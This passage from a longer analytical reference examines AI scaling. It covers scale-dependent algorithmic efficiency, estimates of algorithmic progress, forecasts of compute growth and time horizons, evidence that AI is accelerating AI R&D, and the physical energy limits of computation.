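| Compute of the newer model (FLOP) | Compute saved by a pure shift | Compute saved by the Transformer |
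|---:|---:|---:|
| 10¹⁶ | 15-fold | 15-fold |
| 10²¹ | 15-fold | 1,300-fold |
| 10²⁶ | 15-fold | 116,000-fold |

After ten orders of magnitude, the bend saves 7,600 times as much compute as the shift. The difference in loss is much smaller. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the shift would still lower the LSTM's reducible loss by 17 per cent, while the Transformer's would be 54 per cent lower than the LSTM's. The bend also reduces the compute needed for further progress. Halving the reducible loss takes 31,000 times as much compute on the LSTM's curve, with or without the shift, and 1,700 times as much on the Transformer's (calculations for this reference). Both factors are far higher than the 49 from the corrected DeepMind fit, which used different text and split it into tokens differently.

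The compute saved by a new method can also grow with scale because the old method becomes more wasteful. Gundlach and colleagues use DeepMind's original loss curve to derive a formula for how much compute OpenAI's 2020 recipe wasted by making models too large. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical notable model's compute in 2023, the corrected recipe reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7. At Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same formula gives a factor of about 270. The old recipe would call for 110 trillion parameters and only 0.7 trillion tokens at that scale (calculations for this reference). No developer followed it that far, so most of the 270-fold saving is not an improvement over what developers were actually doing.

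### How fast methods have improved

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the pace from published results. They collected test losses for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, an older research collection. They then took DeepMind's formula and replaced its parameters and tokens with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the date of publication:

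N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)),

where Y is the publication date, Y₀ a reference date, and a and b are rates of progress that the fit determines. Together, these rates imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly factors of 5.3 to 1.8. In the version that Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, even a 90 per cent interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year (annual factors calculated for this reference).

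The central rate, extended over 2014 to 2023, gives a 22,000-fold gain from better methods, during a period when physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that no comparison in their data shows a saving close to that large. Newer models also tended to have more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by an order of magnitude.

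*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a later study also led by Ho, uses item-response scores instead of loss. It found that b, the part of capability that reflects the quality of the methods, rose by 0.297 units a year among the most capable models. Getting one year's rise from compute instead would take e^(0.297/k) times as much compute, where k is the return to compute. With the average Llama value of k, 0.168, that is about 6 times as much.

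The plausible range is from 1 to 50, mostly because k is very uncertain. A lower k raises the exponent in two ways. Compute then explains less of the observed rise in capability, which leaves more for better methods, and that larger remainder is divided by a smaller k. The estimate is fourfold a year with the k measured in Llama 2, twentyfold with that of Llama 3.1, and 2.7-fold with a k estimated from all models instead of single families. Direct comparisons of similar models are no more reliable. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating this naively gives a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, each year.

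Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total efficiency gain from individual innovations. They removed one innovation at a time from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch from LSTMs, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale, although multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7. Including published estimates for better text, better tokenization and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, brings the combined factor to about 76.

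In the reconstruction, two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the much larger historical gain, measured in orders of magnitude. Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the switch to Transformers and the correction of OpenAI's recipe together reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300, and everything else reduces it by another factor of 2.6. The combined factor of 3,360 implies a gain of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

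That reconstruction extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond experiments at roughly 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were 25 per cent smaller, with the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total gain would be 485-fold; if it were 25 per cent larger, the total would be 35,860-fold. Gundlach and colleagues also compare their total with the 22,000-fold gain as if both covered the same years, and find a 6.5-fold gap, but the 22,000-fold figure starts in 2014. Over the eleven years their total covers, a 2.8-fold yearly gain would be about 93,000-fold, so the gap is nearer 28-fold (calculation for this reference).

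The estimates also measure different things. Ho's 2024 figure covers only text prediction, while the later figure depends on benchmark scores, which also rise when a developer adds reinforcement learning or lets a model reason for longer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times the pre-training compute. Spread over three years, that change alone would raise a 2.8-fold yearly gain to a sixfold one (calculation for this reference).

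Physical compute grows fivefold a year, so the range of 1 to 50 for the annual efficiency multiplier implies that effective compute grows by 0.7 to 2.4 orders of magnitude a year (calculation for this reference). A threefold annual gain in efficiency is a reasonable working figure for text prediction, but the evidence is too weak to support a forecast that would change if the figure were two or six.

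A small model called nanochat offers a rough check. According to the forum post, it costs $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on GPT-2 seven years earlier. By the post's guess, the 600-fold drop in cost comes from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 8 for better text, 5 for better learning algorithms and 2.5 for software tuned to the hardware. The last three multiply to 100, or 1.9-fold a year (calculation for this reference). GPT-2 is small by current standards, so we would expect this slower pace if part of the gain appears only at larger scales.

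### Does progress only lower the constant?

In his Forethought essay, Ord argues that algorithmic progress does not change AI's poor returns to scale. If improving quality took exponentially more compute before a year of progress, it still does afterwards, but with a constant a third as large. He adds that computer scientists would not be impressed by an exponential-time algorithm whose constant kept falling.

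The switch from LSTMs to Transformers changed the scaling exponent. If we measure accuracy as the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the compute needed rises as the 15th power of accuracy for LSTMs and the 11th for Transformers (calculation for this reference). Ord is therefore wrong if he means that better algorithms never improve the scaling itself, but his wider complaint holds because an 11th power is still steep.

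He is closer to the truth about the years since. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several later innovations from their Transformer, its exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Over ten orders of magnitude of compute, that difference would make the saving only 2.8 times larger (calculation for this reference). The forum post contains a similar guess, that better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction of OpenAI's recipe. But neither estimate includes reinforcement learning, and Gundlach and colleagues tested nothing introduced after 2023. Ho's 2024 team also found that formulas with exponents that change over time fit the historical data almost as well as their preferred one.

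Ord's comparison with computer science also gives too little weight to a constant factor that falls every year. A single threefold reduction in the compute required matters little when that requirement grows exponentially, but a threefold reduction every year cancels a threefold annual increase. On a logarithmic curve that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, this rate of improvement in methods would alone add 4.8 points a year (calculation for this reference). The Rosetta Stone study estimates that the best models would still gain about 0.3 units of capability a year if training compute stopped growing, a little over half of their actual pace.

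That conclusion assumes that the gains are shifts. Suppose instead that researchers made no discoveries after the Transformer and developers simply trained larger ones. Efficiency compared with LSTMs would still seem to improve every year, because the Transformer's saving grows with scale. According to the forum post, this explains much of the eight-month halving time. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. Measured against LSTMs, their efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year, but against ordinary Transformers it stays at a factor of two. A figure for effective compute therefore means little without the older method used for comparison, and a fast historical rate doesn't guarantee improvement over the methods developers use now.

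### Efficiency that must keep doubling

In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu interprets the compute in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work a plain reference version of the model would need, with every parameter active and all arithmetic at one precision. Developers can do equivalent work with less energy by using better chips, less precise numbers, networks that activate only some of their parameters, or better software. On this reading, these improvements don't change the loss curve, but they reduce the energy needed to reach a given point on it.

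Lu then asks how much logical compute a developer can accumulate with a constant supply of power. If efficiency doubles β times a year and the first year's budget buys C₀ at the initial efficiency, the total after t years is

C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2)).

Accumulating 3,000 times C₀ takes about 3,000 years with no gains in efficiency, 20 years if efficiency doubles every two years, and six years if it doubles every six months (calculations for this reference).

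In the long run, Lu's formula makes the reducible loss shrink as 2^(−κβt), where κ is the exponent of the scaling law and β is the rate of doubling. Only the product of the two matters, and the Transformer's exponent is 39 per cent higher than the LSTM's. On these curves, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer therefore had the same long-run effect as a 39 per cent faster rate of doubling (calculation for this reference). Lu holds κ fixed and so leaves out improvements in the exponent, which may be the most valuable kind of algorithmic progress.

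Developers don't need such fast doubling as long as they can keep multiplying their spending. Lu also concedes that AI has no agreed rate of doubling. His examples range from 0.75 doublings a year for image recognition to 4.1 for the price of using a language model of fixed quality, though he notes that they aren't directly comparable. The first figure also fits his framework poorly, because it measures a fall in the number of operations needed for a result, while his efficiency term measures the cost of supplying those operations.

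### Compute for experiments

Better methods may be hard to find without large amounts of compute, because a gain that grows with scale can look unimportant in a small test. If the fitted curves held at much lower compute, LSTMs and Transformers would perform equally well at about 10¹³ FLOP, and LSTMs would perform better below that (calculation for this reference). Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some valuable methods make small models worse, which would lead researchers with little compute to reject them.

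The history of OpenAI's recipe fits this concern. The forum post suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it did little harm until training runs became very large, and partly because finding it took many expensive runs. If that is right, larger budgets made the discovery both more useful and easier to make.

But researchers don't always need a large run to detect a scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues found the difference between the two exponents with final experiments that took three days on eight GPUs of a type released in 2017. They already knew which designs to compare, and they tested each at many sizes, so they could see the slope even though every model was small. A developer considering a very expensive run on a new design would want more assurance than an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude can give. Compute may therefore limit developers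 more in confirming a scale-dependent improvement than in thinking of it. A small test should be enough to confirm an improvement that is the same at every scale.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) takes the importance of scale-dependent methods as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress will fail if compute keeps growing. If physical compute stopped growing, savings from known methods would probably stop growing too, even before a shortage of compute for experiments slowed the search for new ones. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain for a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP at perhaps 20-fold, which is 1.3-fold a year over the same eleven years instead of 2.1-fold (calculation for this reference).

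## When compute growth turns from exponential to linear

As long as training compute grows by a constant factor each year, logarithmic returns produce steady annual gains. If compute instead grew by a constant amount each year, the gains would shrink. Write linear growth as C = C₀(1 + st), where s is the yearly addition as a share of the starting level. On the logarithmic curve y = a + b log₁₀ C, the score then rises at a rate of

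dy/dt = b / (ln 10 × (t + 1/s)).

Once t is much larger than 1/s, the rate is roughly proportional to 1/t, so the gain in year 20 is about half the gain in year 10. A larger yearly addition brings early gains forward but barely changes later ones.

Suppose the score follows a power law in compute, y = kC^p. If compute grows exponentially, by a factor of g each year, the score is multiplied by g^p each year. If compute grows linearly, adding a fraction s of its starting level each year, the score after t years has grown polynomially by a factor of (1 + st)^p, and its percentage growth rate shrinks roughly as p/t.

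Suppose compute has been growing fivefold a year, so that over the past year it rose by 0.8 times its current level. If it now grows by that same amount every year, the next tenfold increase takes 11 years instead of 1.4, and a hundredfold increase takes 124 years instead of 2.9. The table shows the effect on two curves from the start of this reference, a logarithmic one that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in compute and a power law with an exponent of 0.301 (calculations for this reference).

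| Years after the switch | Compute | Logarithmic curve: points gained that year | Power law: score relative to the start |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 17 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

If compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the logarithmic curve would have gained 7 points every year, and the power law would have reached 127 times its starting score after ten years. The waiting times depend on how one defines the last increment. Just before the switch, compute was rising by ln 5 (1.6) times its current level per year. If it kept growing by that fixed amount each year, the tenfold increase would take 5.6 years and the hundredfold increase 62.

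Strictly linear growth is unlikely while chips keep improving. If spending stayed constant and chip performance per dollar kept growing at its recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, compute would still grow exponentially, increasing tenfold every 5.8 years. This path would give less compute than the linear one for about three years, but it would reach the hundredfold increase after 11.5 years instead of 124 (calculations for this reference).

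Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, shows how much a forecast can depend on which kind of growth it assumes. He guessed that AI would be able to do all remote work when the chip maker Nvidia's revenue reached about $20 trillion a year. If revenue grew exponentially, that would take seven to eight years. But revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter since early 2023, and at that pace it would take centuries. Erdil considered the linear forecast too pessimistic and chose a path in between, on which the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles.

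### From compute growth to horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizons. They start by assuming that the horizon H depends only on effective compute:

H = f(A × C),

where C is training compute and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. They then assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute:

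dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the compute developers use for experiments. A positive β means improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, and λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Whitfill and his co-authors estimate that A takes only months to settle into this growth rate when compute is growing as fast as it has been.

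The growth rate of the horizon is γ times the combined growth rate of C and A, where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. If training and experimental compute both grow at a rate r, then

growth rate of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × r.

From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the model's assumptions, γ must also be constant, which makes f a power law. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

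These rates are logarithmic, so halving the rate of fourfold annual growth gives twofold growth. Whitfill and colleagues set γ to about 0.454 and λ/β to about 0.95. With those values, fourfold annual growth in compute doubles the horizon every 6.8 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months. Twofold growth doubles it every 13.6 months. If compute switched to the linear path in the table, the horizon would lengthen only about sevenfold in ten years, even if algorithms adjusted immediately (calculations for this reference).

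To check the constant γ, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with each family trained using one set of methods. They measured horizons directly for Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred them from benchmark scores. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the variation left after giving each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level.

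The Llama models all trained on the same text, so the larger ones had less text per parameter. Correcting for this with DeepMind's loss formula raised the figure to 94.9 per cent. A curve that flattens at higher compute reached 97.2 per cent. The check supports a power law over about four orders of magnitude, but also gives some reason to expect γ to fall. The paper acknowledges that two model families are not decisive evidence.

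For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information. On this path, compute grows at about its earlier rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Longer horizons and higher success rates are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. With the flattening curve, even the one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

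### The assumption about research labour

The model leaves out researchers and assumes that only experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, so AI systems that do research cannot speed it up. Whitfill and colleagues say this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems rapidly become more capable by improving their own algorithms, without more compute. Erdil mostly accepts the assumption. He expects a shortage of compute to hold back even a huge increase in research effort, because important improvements often depend on scale. But he gave a 10 per cent chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled.

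An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the model, using a formula in which more labour can make up for less compute. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The reduction shrinks much further if AI systems also count as researchers. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year while effective research labour grows fourfold a year, horizon growth falls by only 15 per cent. If effective labour grew 6.7-fold a year, horizon growth would not fall at all (calculations for this reference). The formula may understate the slowdown, because under it a shortage of compute can never stop progress completely.

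*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the opposite extreme, in which more capable AI makes research faster. In its model, the pace of progress grows with the square root of research compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. But the model starts with an automated programmer and assumes that a system better than top human experts would make research ten times as fast with the same compute. If compute doubles every six months, the first half of the path between these two systems takes 15 months and the second half about three. If research compute stopped growing, the second half would still take less than a third as long as the first (calculation for this reference). These numbers depend on the assumed strength of the feedback, so they show what such feedback could do but aren't evidence that it exists.

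### The forecast after one year

Horizons have grown much faster than Whitfill and colleagues expected. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as their paper, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, horizons would have reached a 40-hour working week in about August 2027. GPT-6 Astra and other recent models reportedly reached roughly that length by autumn 2026. A one-month horizon is two more doublings away, so even at the old rate it would arrive around the end of 2027, before the forecast slowdown begins (calculations for this reference). The 2033 date therefore looks several years too late, although METR has changed its tasks and the working-week figure is second-hand.

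Compute growth has been close to the assumed path. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Because chips are also improving, Epoch AI expects computing power to grow about fourfold again. If so, horizons doubling every 3.6 months, as they have recently, would be growing about twice as fast relative to compute as under the original seven-month trend (calculation for this reference).

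The constant ratio was already doubtful before 2026. Epoch AI found that two separate trends fit capability measures, including the logarithm of METR's horizons, better than one. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Heavier use of reinforcement learning and inference compute began at about the same time, so the change in trend has no single clear cause.

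The most direct evidence on the missing feedback is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an 11-week study with access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that capability scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to AI assistance. For compute growth alone to explain the 1.9-fold faster pace, it would have had to increase from fourfold to 14-fold a year (calculation for this reference).

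The finding weakens the forecast, but other researchers can't fully check it because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Whitfill and colleagues' model also depends on total research compute, and growth in training compute alone does not show how fast experiments grew.

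Another explanation is a single large improvement. In May, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos might owe its lead to an unusually large increase in training compute that could not continue. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos without a faster trend, but argues that Anthropic's later unreleased models rule this out.

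Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Progress, however, had less than doubled. The employees may have overestimated their gains, or most staff may not yet have had the model for long. We would also expect this gap if compute for experiments, or some other scarce input, still limited what extra labour could achieve. AI assistance may therefore have broken the strict proportionality without making compute unimportant.

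### Why compute growth may slow

Forecasters have predicted a compute slowdown before. In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that compute could not keep growing as fast as it had over the previous decade and that the slowdown might already have begun. It cited the cost of training, the supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors as obstacles. The largest models' compute had grown 600,000-fold between 2012 and 2020, or 5.3-fold a year (calculation for this reference), and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The obstacles were real, but developers overcame them by spending far more.

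Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) also centers its forecast on spending growth. He estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because their cost was growing 2.35-fold. At that rate, a system that cost about $25 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028 and another costing $770 billion in 2030. He found the 2028 system barely plausible and did not expect the 2030 system unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Without further spending growth, computing power would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, which was improving 1.4-fold a year. He projected that training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028 and then take another 22 years to grow 2,000-fold again.

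One commenter objected that chip makers would have to accept lower profits once demand stopped growing so fast, and that chip production would keep expanding. He suggested 1.56-fold annual growth, which by this report's calculation would shorten the 22 years to 17. Nesov replied that eliminating all avoidable profit margins would be a one-time change that saved less than three years.

Nesov also expects text to run short at about the same time. Mixture-of-experts models need less compute but more text than ordinary models. He calculates that a model that uses 1/32 of its parameters at a time and is trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, an unfiltered web archive, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Returns per operation could therefore fall just as compute growth slows.

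Leading developers have so far grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, a 20 per cent share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. After that, they can't grow faster than the total supply for long. Keeping up fourfold growth would require yearly investment to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030 (last figure calculated for this reference).

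Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI earlier estimated lead times of about half a year for buying tens of thousands of GPUs, one to two years for a data centre, two to three for a very large power plant and four to five for a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors are reluctant to pay for a thousandfold increase at once because they want to see what each step earns, so longer lead times also delay the decision to take the next step. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, instead of 2030 as the trend suggested.

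Some projects finish much sooner than these estimates. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Developers can also keep training runs growing for a while by moving compute from other uses. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes about a tenth of a developer's research compute. On that assumption, moving the rest to training would increase training compute at most tenfold and leave none for experiments.

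Longer training runs are another temporary source of growth in training compute. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods become available in the meantime. Developers should reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, fivefold annual growth in compute would then fall to 3.6-fold (calculation for this reference).

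### The newest spending plans

Spending data from late 2026 show no turn to linear growth yet. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. They plan to invest $720 to 740 billion over the whole year, and he thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. TrendForce forecasts that the combined investment of nine American and Chinese companies will rise by 106 per cent in 2026 and 60 per cent in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). If chip performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49-fold a year and the share of investment spent on chips stays the same, the computing power these companies buy would grow 3.1-fold in 2026 and 2.4-fold in 2027 (calculation for this reference). That is still exponential growth, but much slower than the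 fivefold yearly trend in training compute.

Plans for the largest data centres suggest a similar rate. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known one, Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest data centre would then grow about 2.2-fold a year (calculation for this reference). Another site may overtake Hyperion, and a training run can use several sites, so this is only a rough guide to how fast the largest runs will grow.

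Paying for the expansion has become harder. According to Fitzgerald, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares and that its market value fell by 13 per cent in a single day after it reported its results. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) reports that Oracle expects its investment to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

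Demand does not yet limit compute growth. Microsoft's finance chief said that customers still wanted more capacity than the company could supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft spent less than analysts had predicted because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Companies have also already committed much of next year's spending, so the figures support a slowdown from 2028 or 2029 better than a sudden stop in 2027. Governments or AI developers could still make the slowdown happen sooner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down.

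### Ord's forecast for 2027

In a February 2026 discussion with Tremlett and other readers, Ord predicted only a bit of slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He compared the growth of compute to a tail-wind that had driven much of AI progress since 2020, and expected its strength to roughly halve. He later added that he did not mean a constant reduction in speed, since pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference each have their own limits.

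Ord's main reason is that steady gains from pre-training, inference and reinforcement learning all require exponentially growing inputs, which can't continue forever. High-quality text for pre-training is running out. More inference raises the cost of each answer, which limits how many customers can afford it. Reinforcement learning had more room to grow. Ord thought its compute could grow about tenfold before matching that of pre-training, and then another tenfold, because OpenAI had shown with GPT-4.5 that it could pay for a run that large. If reinforcement learning compute grew tenfold a year, it would use up this room by early 2028. At fivefold a year, it would do so by about the end of 2028 (calculations for this reference).

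Ord did not rule out a new way of using compute that would restart the process. He also warned that benchmark results, including METR's horizons, might keep improving even if progress became less useful in practice.

Progress in 2026 went against Ord's expectation of a small slowdown. The Epoch Capabilities Index ended the period above its earlier trend, and METR measured an acceleration at Anthropic. But METR's explanation fits Ord's other prediction, that compute would no longer be the main determinant of the pace of progress and AI researchers would matter more. If AI systems can do much of the researchers' work, progress can speed up even as compute contributes less. The small gap between the published compute estimates for Grok 4 and Astra is also weak evidence that training compute is contributing less.

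The effects of a compute slowdown may also take years to appear. A commenter on Nesov's post expects that if compute growth slows greatly by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the compute they already have. He guesses that even if new compute and hiring stopped completely, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Rapid progress in 2027 would therefore count against Ord's date, but it would be weak evidence of how long progress could continue without fast-growing compute.

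## Orders of magnitude left before physical limits

Physics sets the final limits on compute, though a shortage of money or chip factories may slow growth within a few years. Erasing information produces heat, and a given amount of matter can probably change its state only so many times a second. Today's computers are very far from both limits. Estimates of how far differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because people disagree about how much information one operation erases and how much energy computers could ever use.

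### The cost of erasing a bit

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains that this is because the laws of motion never turn two different physical states into the same state. Erasure sets a bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the difference between the two cases must survive elsewhere, such as in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. A 2012 *Nature* paper, cited in *Landauer-Limited Dissipation in Quantum-Flux-Parametron Logic* (2025), reported experimental verification of the principle.

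At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, convert this to FLOP. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it loses 8 bits. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so 6.5 orders of magnitude remain. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes 14 gigawatt-hours at today's efficiency and less than 5 kilowatt-hours at the limit (calculation for this reference).

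Refrigeration doesn't reduce the total energy needed for an erasure. At 30 kelvin, an erasure releases only a tenth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, but even an ideal refrigerator must use nine times that much energy to move the heat into surroundings at 300 kelvin (calculation for this reference).

### How many erasures per operation?

Ordinary circuits erase information at almost every gate. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three combinations of inputs. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, describe a 4-bit multiplier made of 16 AND gates and 12 adders. If each of the 28 components erases about one bit, a 4-bit multiplication takes about 28 erasures. The size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplication takes about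 110 erasures, eleven times the assumed ten.

In practice, each erasure also uses more energy than the minimum. A transistor that held a bit with an energy of only kT ln 2 would lose it to thermal noise almost at once, and reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Chips also switch many transistors that control the arithmetic without performing it. Ho and his co-authors allow for 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation. The table converts all the estimates to 8-bit operations (calculations for this reference).

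| Assumption | FLOP per joule | Orders above 10¹³ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| 110 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.5 |
| 110 erasures, with 10 to 100 times the energy for reliability | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Central estimate for transistors alone | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.7 |
| Central estimate for transistors and wires | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 |

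A chip could get down to ten erasures only by erasing nothing in the intermediate steps. The figure of 6.5 orders therefore already depends on a good deal of reversible computing, which Davidson and colleagues treat as a possible extra. But ten is not a strict minimum. A chip that multiplies by a stored parameter still has the parameter afterwards, and if it also keeps the other input, it doesn't have to erase even the 8 bits.

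### The limits of present chip technology

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from pairs of transistors that lose most of their stored energy as heat whenever they switch. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS processors can perform at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. After adjusting for precision, that is about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when they wrote.

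Much of the remaining loss comes from wires. The energy needed to charge them is proportional to their length, their number, their capacitance per centimetre and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but capacitance per centimetre hardly changed between 2007 and 2022. The estimate optimistically allows for up to a tenfold reduction in this capacitance, and for voltages as low as 0.1 volts instead of today's 0.7. Spreading the wires out would also lower their capacitance, but signals would have to travel further, and light covers only 16 centimetres in one H100 clock cycle.

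The estimated 207-fold remaining improvement has a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, which gives a range of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Graphics processors have doubled their efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that rate the 207-fold improvement would take 21 years (calculations for this reference). The estimate may be too high because it treats short wires inside the arithmetic unit as typical. By the paper's figures, fetching a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times the energy of a 16-bit operation (calculation for this reference). Chips spread this energy over many operations by reusing each number they fetch.

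Other specialists expect less improvement. According to slides from Sandia (2023), an American national laboratory, conventional CMOS is only about ten times below its ultimate low-level efficiency. Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, find a "dire picture of diminishing returns" in the semiconductor industry's own roadmaps. Frank works for Vaire, which develops reversible chips, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Still, Sandia's tenfold limit is less than two standard deviations below the central estimate of 207-fold, so the two estimates are compatible.

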